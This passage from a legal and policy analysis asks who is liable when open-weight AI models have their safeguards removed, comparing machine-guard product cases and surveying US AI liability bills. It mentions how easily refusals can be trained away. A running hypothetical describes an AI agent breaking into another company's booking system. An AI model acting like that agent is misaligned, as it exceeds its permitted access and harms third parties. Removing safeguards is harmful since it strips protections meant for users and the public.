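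Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his right hand and lower forearm to a meat grinder at a grocery store in 1993. According to *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (Calabresi, 1998), a federal appeals decision, Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard but no warning against using it unguarded. Hobart then learned that many buyers were removing the guards, and in 1962 it began putting warnings on its grinders. The guard came off while the store owned the machine. The trial judge dismissed Liriano's design claim but let the jury decide whether Hobart should have warned users.

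Calabresi's court asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether a failure-to-warn claim can survive when the modification defence defeats a design claim. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the Court of Appeals held that it can. It reasoned that the arguments against making manufacturers design for every later alteration are weaker, or don't apply, when the manufacturer only has to warn. The jury assigned only 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the store, and a second jury found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury.

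Some other states give foreseeability more weight. Pennsylvania courts ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have expected the alteration. In a 1994 case before the Pennsylvania Superior Court, an employer had wanted one worker to run two blenders, so it had removed a device that kept both of the operator's hands occupied. Davis, an injured worker, conceded that the accident could not have happened with the device in place but argued that the manufacturer should have foreseen its removal. That argument would have failed in New York under Cooke's opinion.

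The difference matters for open weights. Developers know that people strip safeguards from released models, and some test for it before release, so a victim would have little trouble with this part of the claim under a foreseeability test. A developer cannot choose the state with the more favourable rule, because a downloaded copy can cause harm in any state.

### Is a downloaded model a product?

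These cases all involved physical objects that somebody had bought. Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If weights are a product, a victim can use product liability rules, some of which do not require proof of carelessness. Otherwise, the victim has to rely mainly on ordinary negligence.

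The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that is not binding unless a court adopts it, leaves open whether a model is a product. It defines a product as tangible property but includes other things if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible property. A mass-market download arguably qualifies, since every user gets the same file and nobody tailors it to each user as a consultant would.

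Products liability does not seem to require a price. The Restatement's rules apply to anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products", wording that Iowa's supreme court adopted in a cigarette case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. "Otherwise distributing" includes giving a product away to promote another line of business. This would cover a company that publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid hosting, but not a university or a hobbyist. Ramakrishnan expects many open-source releases to fall outside products liability because they involve no commercial sale or distribution.

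A developer that persuades a court that its weights are not a product may find it harder to use the modification defence, which developed to protect manufacturers of products. The court might still extend the defence to the developer, since Cooke applied it to negligence as well as strict liability.

There is little case law on AI to resolve any of this. A federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product in 2025 and refused to dismiss a claim against its maker, Character Technologies, but the parties agreed to settle the following January. The other lawsuits Ramakrishnan lists are against Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI over services those companies ran themselves. None of the cases in the article concerns a developer's liability for a copy of an open-weight model that someone else downloaded and ran.

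### Which machine does an open-weight model resemble?

Someone who trains away a model's refusals disables a safeguard they find inconvenient, much as the employer did by cutting a hole in Robinson's gate. If a court accepts this comparison, the developer is not liable under New York law for the model's design, even if it expected people to remove the refusals.

However, the comparison is imperfect because a model's safeguards only reduce the chance of harmful behaviour, whereas Cooke stressed that the accident would have been impossible if the employer had left the machine intact. As under the EU directive, the defence fails if the original model would have broken in too, and the parties would then have to argue about whether the model was defective as released.

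A victim would prefer to compare the model with Lopez's forklift, because the model has both of the features that persuaded the intermediate court. Ramakrishnan writes that removing a model's safeguards takes only "a modicum of technical sophistication", and a stripped model will do things the original refuses to do. The developer also published the weights knowing that people would alter them, whereas Reed-Prentice never wanted its customers to alter its machine.

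But allowing people to alter a product is different from designing it so that it can run without its guard. The Court of Appeals relied on evidence about the guard itself, and a developer may welcome fine-tuning for languages or paperwork while wanting the refusals to stay. A victim would need more specific evidence, such as a second version that the developer released without refusal training, instructions for switching refusals off, or marketing aimed at people who want an "uncensored" model. Without such evidence, the developer probably has the stronger argument when somebody removes the safeguards on purpose.

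Responsibility is less clear when the developer encouraged a change that made the product more dangerous. New York courts considered a similar question in 2004, after a man died in an accident with a baler, a machine that compresses material into bales. The owner had added stairs and a service platform near the opening. The manufacturer blamed this modification, but the judges refused to end the case in its favour because the manufacturer's operations manual had encouraged the use of a platform. Developers of open-weight models often publish guides to fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning weakens the safeguards, those guides seem similar to the baler's manual.

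The closest precedent for accidental damage involves a post hole digger. The farmer who owned it removed the plastic shield covering its rotating shaft because the shield had broken beyond repair. A 16-year-old, Jessica Bowers, later lost her right arm when the shaft caught her jacket. The manufacturer knew from its own field tests that the shield could hit the ground during drilling, but it never tested how many impacts the shield could survive.

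Abdus-Salaam (2014), in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, wrote for New York's highest court that the modification defence does not automatically protect a manufacturer whose safety feature was badly designed. The farmer had thrown away a guard that no longer worked, whereas Robinson's employer had bypassed a working one to suit its own needs. The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million that put 67% of the liability on the companies that made, distributed and sold the digger and 30% on the farmer.

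Judge Smith objected that the digger was safe as long as the shield stayed on, and that the farmer could have bought a new shield for $40 and fitted it in half an hour. That is a fair point about the farmer, who could see that the shield was gone, but it is weaker against a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own records, because the firm may not know that doing so has damaged the model's safeguards.

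A developer that knows routine fine-tuning damages safeguards, but never measures how much, is therefore in a similar position to the digger's manufacturer. It still has two good replies. First, the court declined to hold that every safety device must last as long as the product. Second, a victim may struggle to show that the developer had a better design available. The victim in the digger case had an expert who proposed sturdier shields at little extra cost, but Ramakrishnan finds that researchers have not yet produced robust safeguards for open models.

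| Case | What happened to the guard | Result for the manufacturer | Closest situation with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson, 1980 | The employer cut a hole in it | Not liable | A user strips the safeguards on purpose |
| Lopez, 1986 | The employer removed a guard that came off easily | Had to face a jury | The developer designs the model to run with or without refusals |
| Liriano, 1998 | It came off, and the machine had no warning | Liable for failing to warn | The developer knows that safeguards come off but does not tell users |
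| Hoover, 2014 | It broke in use, and the owner removed it | Liable for the design | Ordinary fine-tuning weakens the safeguards |

### Warnings that the victim never sees

The supplier in the logistics example may have a claim over a missing warning even though it will never read the model's documentation. New York courts held in 2005 that the duty to warn extends to anyone whom a missing warning exposes to a foreseeable risk. A warning would protect the supplier by changing what the logistics firm does.

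Liriano's case returned to the federal appeals court in 1999, in an opinion reprinted by Open Casebook. Hobart argued that everybody knows meat grinders are dangerous. The court compared a road sign warning of a steep hill, which drivers can already see, with one pointing to a flatter road they may not know exists. It reasoned that a manufacturer may have to tell users about a safer alternative even when the danger is obvious, so Hobart should have told workers that guards were available and that they should not use the grinder without one.

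By this standard, a general statement that fine-tuning may affect safety is of little use to a business. The developer would do better to explain which tests to run after fine-tuning, what results to expect from an intact model, and which tools to withhold from an agent until it passes the tests.

Hobart also argued that Liriano had not proved that a warning would have made any difference. The court replied that failing to warn is careless precisely because it tends to lead to injuries like his, and that this was enough proof unless Hobart produced evidence to the contrary. The supplier could use the same reasoning. If the developer gave no warning about fine-tuning, it would have to produce evidence that the firm would have ignored one.

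As Calabresi notes, New York manufacturers may have to warn about dangers they discover only after the sale. An open-weight developer who discovers a danger after release can at least put a notice on the download page, though the notice would not reach someone who got the model from a third party that omitted it.

Warnings also have limits as a defence. The post hole digger carried labels warning users not to operate it without its shield, and the trial court dismissed the claim that the warnings were inadequate. The companies still lost because of the design. OpenAI's warning that attackers could retrain gpt-oss-120b would therefore help the company against a claim that it failed to warn, but would not settle whether the model's safeguards were good enough.

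### Negligence and the later wrongdoer

Ramakrishnan regards negligence as the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, and argues that it is the best foundation for governing them. A negligence claim does not depend on whether the model was sold or counts as a product, so a developer that gives its weights away can be liable. The duty of care also generally extends to anyone the conduct foreseeably puts at risk of injury, including strangers.

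Courts have largely yet to decide what counts as reasonable care for an open release. Ramakrishnan points out that people may find ways to bring out some of a model's capabilities only after its release, when an open-weight developer can no longer withdraw it. This suggests that a careful developer would test more thoroughly before an open release than before a closed one. But open weights also let outside researchers do safety work that they can't do on a closed model. A court can weigh such benefits under negligence, which Ramakrishnan considers an advantage over stricter rules.

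Liability may also discourage developers from looking for problems. A developer that retrains its own model to see how dangerous it could become creates a record that a victim can later use to show that the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan considers this incentive perverse because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks, and argues that regulation is needed to counteract it. The digger case weakens the incentive a little, because the lack of testing in that case helped the victim.

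Even a careless developer may escape liability if a later act is a superseding cause, meaning an act so unexpected, or so independent of what the developer did, that the law treats it as the real cause of the harm. Deliberate crimes by strangers often qualify. But under the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, a later wrong does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that wrong was likely. Fuchsberg's dissent gives the classic example of an adult who hands a loaded gun to a boy and can't avoid liability by pointing out that the boy fired it.

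Whether this exception covers open weights depends on why the release was careless. If a developer publishes a model that is excellent at hacking and that anyone can strip of its safeguards in an afternoon, the obvious danger is that somebody will strip it and use it to hack. It would be strange to excuse the developer because that happened. If the only complaint is that the developer wrote poor documentation, a criminal's attack has little to do with that failing and is more likely to break the chain of causation.

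The comparison with the gun is also imperfect, because the adult knew who was getting the gun and Reed-Prentice knew exactly what its customer would do. A developer that publishes weights for everyone knows only that some people who download them will misuse them. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to cover developers that carelessly entrust highly dangerous models to others, even if the models have no defect. But courts would have to decide whether releasing a model to everyone is the worst form of careless entrustment or doesn't count as entrustment.

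Another gap in negligence law is that American courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under established doctrine, the customer cannot recover in negligence from the developer or anyone else. A business may have the same problem if an agent breaks into its booking system.

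Ramakrishnan proposes two changes that judges could make without new legislation. The first is a duty on developers to take care not to release agents that do things, such as breaking into a computer system, that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The second would let a jury infer carelessness from such behaviour alone, so victims would not need experts to explain what went wrong in training.

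The first change would help the supplier considerably if a court adopted it. The second suits closed models better, because bad behaviour is fair evidence that the developer did something wrong when the developer both trained and ran the model. If others have altered the model since its release, they may have caused the behaviour, and a jury would need to know more before blaming the developer.

### Could running advanced AI be abnormally dangerous?

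Porcaro proposes strict liability for advanced AI, as for blasting with dynamite, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Porcaro argues that models with strong hacking skills remain dangerous however careful everyone is, because their guardrails are bound to be imperfect. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from interpreting cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires, and would give companies a financial reason to develop better safeguards.

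Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan cites among the advocates of strict liability, would have courts add punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. He reasons that no company could pay for a catastrophe, so ordinary compensation gives companies too little incentive to prevent one.

The Restatement (Third) sets a demanding test, under which an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss, but thinks courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm. The common-use requirement may be just as hard to meet, because so many people and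 businesses already use AI. A victim would do better to define the activity narrowly, for example as running a highly capable hacking model without safeguards.

Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers, because judges may see social value in the technology. Ramakrishnan makes the related objection that under strict liability, a developer bears the full cost of accidents but collects only part of the benefit its model brings to others. The developer may then withhold capabilities worth releasing. This objection is especially strong for free weights, because their developer may earn nothing from most of the people who benefit.

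Even if the doctrine applied, it might not make the developer liable. Courts have generally imposed this kind of liability on those who carry out the dangerous activity, such as a blasting company, and not on those who supply the materials, such as a dynamite manufacturer. Porcaro's proposal likewise would make the host and the user pay. A victim of an agent built on open weights could then sue the firm that ran it without proving carelessness, but would need a different legal theory to sue the developer.

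### If the supplier sued in New York

Suppose the logistics firm and the supplier are both in New York. Workers' compensation law generally stops employees from suing their own employer, so the injured workers in most of the guard cases sued the manufacturer instead. The supplier has the advantage of being able to sue the logistics firm directly. The firm was careless on any reasonable view, because it set no limits on what its agent could do on other companies' websites.

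The rule on financial loss is the main obstacle to the supplier's claim, whether against the firm or the developer. The supplier would argue that the agent damaged its booking system, which is property, and that the repairs and the compensation it paid resulted from that damage. It is uncertain whether a court would treat altered software and a deleted record as property damage. The supplier can't easily claim an intentional tort either, because nobody at the firm meant the agent to break in.

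If the claim overcomes this obstacle, the developer faces the greatest risk of liability in variant A. It expected businesses to fine-tune the model on data like shipping records, and the safeguards failed under ordinary use, much as the digger's shield did. The supplier would still have to show that the weights are a product or that the developer was negligent, and also that sturdier safeguards were feasible. A claim that the developer failed to warn may be easier to prove, unless its documentation told users to test the model again after fine-tuning. Even if the supplier wins, a jury might well divide responsibility as one did between Hobart and the grocery store, assigning most of it to the business that used the machine.

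Variant B is close to Robinson's case. The firm consciously removed a safety feature because it interfered with its work. New York's modification defence should protect the developer unless the supplier can show that the model was designed to run without refusals. The firm would have learned little from a warning. In Pennsylvania, the supplier could still argue that the developer should have foreseen the removal, but would also have to show that the model was defective.

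The same defence should protect the developer in variant C, because it applies whether the buyer or a stranger altered the product. The stranger is harder to excuse, because someone who publishes a stripped copy intends people to use it without safeguards. That puts the stranger closer than the developer to the forklift manufacturer's position. If the copy was labelled "uncensored", however, the firm knew the safeguards had been removed. A jury that could find both the stranger and the firm liable would probably still assign most of the responsibility to the firm, because it chose that copy for an agent with access to other companies' systems.

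## American statutes and bills that divide liability

In the machine guard cases, judges decided after the fact whether a manufacturer was liable for a product that someone else had altered. Legislators can settle this question for AI in advance. Their statutes and proposals differ on who is responsible for a modified model, what a deployer is liable for, and whether publishing the weights changes the developer's liability. The few statutes in force leave most of these questions to the courts, and the more ambitious texts are bills, drafts or templates.

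### SB 1047 and copies below the threshold

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

This duty extended to derivatives of the model, including unaltered copies and copies combined with other software, which would include an agent. The original developer also remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. A modifier who met both conditions became the developer of a new model.

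SB 1047's computing threshold was 30% of the minimum for a covered model, close to the EU's one-third. But the bill was much clearer than the EU guidelines about modifications below the threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the original developer would have remained responsible for copies modified this way.

Critics objected that open-weight developers could not control what other people did with their models. The bill partly addressed this objection by requiring only reasonable care, and by requiring shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled. Developers would still have had to decide before release whether foreseeable modifications made publishing the weights too risky.

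Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 for a different reason, arguing that it singled out large models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. This is in effect an argument for paying more attention to deployers, who had few duties under the bill.

### Law in force in California and New York

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog. In the logistics example, neither the developer nor the firm could argue that the agent broke into the booking system by itself, and neither could the stranger in variant C. The rule is the same for open and closed models.

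AB 316 does not give the supplier a claim, so the supplier must still prove negligence or some other wrong. The defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame each other.

Srinivasan objects that AB 316 assumes a single agent. A firm's agent may pass part of its task to another company's agent, which then calls a third, without any human choosing that combination. The statute does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence. Presumably all of them do, because each developed or used one of the systems. Dividing the loss among them is harder, and Srinivasan recommends mandatory logs of every handoff between agents to give courts evidence for doing so.

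California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (text reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each model they release. The state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks these rules, but the Act does not determine who compensates a victim. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and does not let victims sue under it.

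Both laws could still influence a lawsuit. If a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, a claimant has good evidence of carelessness. The laws provide no comparable evidence against a deployer, because they do not require a firm that only runs an agent to publish anything.

### When a deployer becomes a developer

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal claim for harm caused by AI systems. It classes these systems as products and covers their distribution as well as their sale, so a developer could not avoid liability just by giving its weights away. Claimants could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer could also be strictly liable if the product was unreasonably dangerous when distributed.

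A deployer is liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification", or if it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the product contrary to its intended use. A substantial modification is a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The developer is not strictly liable for harm that such a modification alone caused.

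This definition works badly for open weights. A licence that lets anyone alter the model arguably authorises every alteration, and a developer that tests what happens when people remove the refusals has clearly anticipated their removal. On this reading, the firm makes no substantial modification even in variant B, and the developer loses its exception. In variant A, the firm does not deliberately change the safeguards. The stranger in variant C does, but someone who only uploads a copy may not be a deployer, because the bill defines deployers as people who use or operate a product. A court could find a substantial modification in variant B by asking whether the developer authorised that particular change, but it would still have to address the word "anticipated".

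The logistics firm would probably be liable anyway, because the bill also counts as a developer anyone who designs or produces an AI system for their own commercial use. The firm built the agent, so it would be responsible for designing it without limits on what it could do on other companies' websites. If the firm had bought a finished agent and supervised it carelessly, the bill would give victims no claim against the firm for that carelessness, and they would have to rely on state negligence law.

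The bill also requires the court to dismiss the deployer if the developer is a party, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can pay, and if the deployer did not substantially modify or misuse the product. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the court may hold the deployer liable in the developer's place. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer.

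A business that uses a foreign open-weight model, such as one from the Chinese developers Z.AI or Moonshot AI, may have to pay for defects it did not create if the developer does not answer a lawsuit. To prevent this, the bill would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. The Attorney General could seek a court order against a developer that refuses, but the order would not remove copies that Americans have already downloaded.

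When both parties are at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is confusing, because joint liability usually means that each defendant can be held liable for the whole loss. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, omits the words about portions, which suggests that the sponsors meant each party to be liable for the whole loss.

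The supplier apparently could not sue under the bill because it is a company. The bill allows private suits only by individuals and classes of individuals, and "individual" in federal statutes normally means a human being. The exclusion of companies is probably a drafting mistake, since the relevant headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". If companies could sue, the bill would remove the supplier's main obstacle in tort law, because it recognises financial injury as harm.

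One argument against legislating now is that courts may provide the answers. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, noted that two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides could soon clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care. But the one against Character Technologies led to a settlement, which creates no precedent.

A more serious problem is that the bill would cover any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, this raises due process and fairness concerns. Retroactive coverage would affect open-weight developers most, because they cannot withdraw or repair models they released under the old rules. The earlier legal duties to design carefully and warn adequately, which supporters could cite in the bill's defense, do not justify applying the new strict liability to old releases.

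Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee the same day. The legislative tracker wtfvote.us lists no later action on its *AI LEAD Act* page. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn included similar rules on modification and misuse in a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, reports that Blackburn's draft, like the AI LEAD Act, would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm.

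### Alterations the developer should have foreseen

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would make a frontier model a product under state law and its developer the manufacturer. The developer would avoid this role only by proving that a third party substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. The third party would then become the manufacturer.

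The exception covers only changes that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. The bill expressly excludes routine fine-tuning and any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Few changes to open-weight models would qualify, so the developer would remain the manufacturer in variants A, B and C. New York's modification defence could give the opposite result in variant B.

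Even if the developer is the manufacturer, a claimant must still prove that the model was defective and caused the harm. Under the bill, the factors courts would consider include how well the safeguards withstand removal through fine-tuning and whether the developer tested for this before publishing the weights. Courts would also consider monitoring after release and the developer's process for updating or withdrawing a model, though an open-weight developer cannot fully provide either.

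The record-keeping rule could also hurt open-weight developers. They must keep logs of the model's behaviour for six years, and a court may draw an adverse inference if they cannot produce the logs. The text does not clearly rule out punishing a developer for lacking logs from other people's computers, although a sensible court would not do so.

If the model is defective, the bill makes everyone in the chain whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, including deployers and distributors, jointly and severally liable. Distributors include businesses that make models available by hosting them, so Hugging Face could be a defendant. When courts divide the loss, they must consider how much each party contributed to the defect and the harm, and what it knew about the model's risks. The logistics firm would probably owe a large share because it gave the agent its tools and left it unsupervised.

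The definition of a frontier developer probably contains an error. It covers anyone who directed a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP *or* who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. Read literally, it could include the logistics firm, which controls its own copy. The accompanying summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), says the bill covers only the small number of companies that train or control the most powerful models. If a legislature changed "or" to "and", the developer in the logistics example, which used only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall outside the bill.

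A developer could reasonably complain that this approach punishes it for predicting what others will do. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues for reform because, if a bad actor's alteration frees the developer from liability, victims can sue only hostile people with little money. This is a strong reason to hold developers liable for foreseeable attacks, but it is weaker in variant B, where the supplier can sue an identifiable business that chose to remove the safeguards.

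### Open weights and catastrophic harm

The other template, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act* (2026), declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Under this template, a company is a frontier developer only if it has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and controls a frontier model.

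Under a separate clause of the ARCH Act, a developer that releases open weights is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any deployment of the model or anything derived from it, if the harm occurs within five years of release. The developer remains liable even if the model is maliciously altered, as long as the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

This clause may treat open-weight developers more gently than closed ones. The general rule covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, without the clause's foreseeability requirement or five-year limit. If the clause replaces the general rule, publishing the weights narrows the developer's liability. If it adds to the general rule, the two limits have little effect on liability for models the developer trained itself. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines.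 A legislature should settle both points before adopting the text.

The ARCH Act exempts deployers, hosts, users and universities from liability, though other laws still apply to them. It also exempts small modifiers, including the stranger in variant C. A developer that pays for a catastrophe can use the Act to seek contribution from other frontier developers, but would need another legal basis to recover from a deployer whose recklessness caused it.

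The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that strict liability would also encourage developers to make models safe before release.

The main objection to the ARCH Act is that no developer could afford to give away a capable model if it had to insure against harm by anyone who might use it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defences and transparency. The Act would not ban these models, but large enough liability could have the same effect. Its supporters can reply that the high damage threshold spares ordinary accidents. If a developer cannot insure a release at any price, that may also be useful evidence about the risk. This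 reasoning is persuasive for models that would substantially help someone build a biological weapon. It is less persuasive for infrastructure disruption, because the bill does not define "significant" disruption.

The ARCH Act would not cover the supplier's loss, which is far too small. The bill would apply if the same agent disabled a port's control systems and a frontier developer had trained the model.

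### Reckless design and reckless deployment

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill after the agent incidents of 2026. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Although Hawley spoke of reckless design and reckless deployment, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes less symmetrical rules:

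- An operator is criminally and civilly liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is criminally and civilly liable if it fails to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking and knows, or should know, that its agent is capable of it.

On this account, the test for developers resembles negligence, while the test for deployers requires actual knowledge. This division is surprising for an open-weight model, since the deployer controls the agent's tools and can stop it. The logistics firm might escape liability in variant A because it didn't know about the damaged safeguards. It would be more exposed in variant B, though it could still argue that it had expected fewer refusals but not a break-in.

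The developer's liability would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Refusal training might be enough for a closed, monitored model. If an open-weight developer knows that users can remove the refusals within hours, a prosecutor could argue that refusal training alone is not reasonable. The developer would answer that nobody has a much better safeguard. A case under the bill could then become a dispute about whether releasing the weights was reasonable at all.

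The bill could help the supplier more than any other federal proposal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets companies that meet its conditions sue for the cost of repairing a hacked system. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Existing law also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so the senators would have to override that rule for their developer provision to work.

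Several Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee worry that regulation would make the United States fall behind China. Hawley replies that companies should answer for harmful products, and that liability would make them take safety more seriously. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail, but people do not normally face prison for something they merely should have known. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm sees a place for criminal law but suggests relying on state tort law too. He told the subcommittee that Congress should adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call reported the hearing).

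Hawley and Murphy announced the bill on 1 October 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October that is closer to Ohm's suggestion. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The supplier would therefore not have to argue about what a careful developer does.

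Trahan's news release refers to harms that developers' own agents cause. With a closed product, it is usually obvious whose agent that is, but the logistics firm's agent could be considered the firm's own, because the firm built it, or the model developer's, because the model's output led to the break-in. If the final bill means the firm, it would help the supplier without burdening open-weight developers. If it means the model's developer, that developer would be strictly liable for agents it has never seen and could fairly object that it had no say in their permissions. Supporters would have to reply that the developer can spread the cost more easily than a victim can, but this is doubtful if the developer gives the model away.

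### Immunity for developers

The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would move liability away from developers. Under the text on congress.wiki, a developer would be immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and maintain documentation that includes the product's known limitations and failure modes. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly, engaged in wilful misconduct or failed to keep the documentation current.

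A doctor who relies on an AI product would therefore remain answerable to the patient, while a developer that disclosed the product's weaknesses would not. Critics can object that a professional cannot test a model as thoroughly as its developer can, and may have to pay for a defect that no documentation revealed. Lummis's supporters can reply that professionals are trained to check an answer and free to reject it. That is reasonable when a lawyer reads a draft contract, but less so when an agent acts before the lawyer sees anything.

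The RISE Act would not affect the logistics case, because booking a loading slot is not a professional service to a client. It still contrasts with the ARCH Act, because it encourages developers to disclose a model's limits and leaves the user to work within them. Open-weight developers could meet the disclosure conditions as easily as closed ones, but someone else's fine-tuning could make their documentation misleading.

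Illinois bill SB 3444 would apply a similar approach to catastrophes. Its definition of critical harm, much like the ARCH Act's, includes 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. But it would limit lawsuits against developers that published safety and transparency reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). After the same disaster, one state could therefore hold the developer liable regardless of care while another protected it unless it was reckless.

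### Federal law and the states

These differences are one reason some in Congress want federal law to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Congress has not enacted any of the federal proposals described here, and unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The federal proposals differ widely in how much state law they would override. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states adopt stronger protections. Blackburn's draft would override some state laws but preserve common law, including most of tort law. PYMNTS reports that the RISE Act would override state liability rules for the professional uses it covers.

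The Great American AI Act, a House draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would go further and, for three years, stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow risk plans, report incidents and accept outside audits, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains.

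This wording would probably threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also threaten any state version of the ARCH Act, which makes development itself an abnormally dangerous activity. AB 316 should be safer because it concerns what defendants can argue in court. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported in June that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

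*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block releases would matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can fully recall the weights once they are released.

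The White House has been inconsistent on developer liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". But the administration's legislative framework would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, according to The Fulcrum. The two positions are compatible when a developer runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face breach. They conflict when someone else removes the safeguards from a released model and uses it for hacking. Congress would have to decide whether that is third-party misuse or a foreseeable result of what the developer built.

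### The texts compared

| Text and status | After a modification | What the deployer answers for | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California; vetoed 2024 | Original developer stays answerable below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP or $10 million | Few duties unless it trains above the threshold | Same duty of care, but no duty to shut down copies beyond the developer's control |
| AB 316, California; in force | Developers, modifiers and users all lose the autonomy defence | Its own fault under ordinary law | Same rule |
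| SB 53, California, in force; RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | No rule on compensating victims | No rule on compensating victims | No separate liability rule |
| AI LEAD Act; in Senate committee | A deployer that makes an unauthorised, unanticipated change is liable as a developer | Substantial modification, intentional misuse, or standing in for an unreachable developer | No separate rule; an open licence may authorise most changes |
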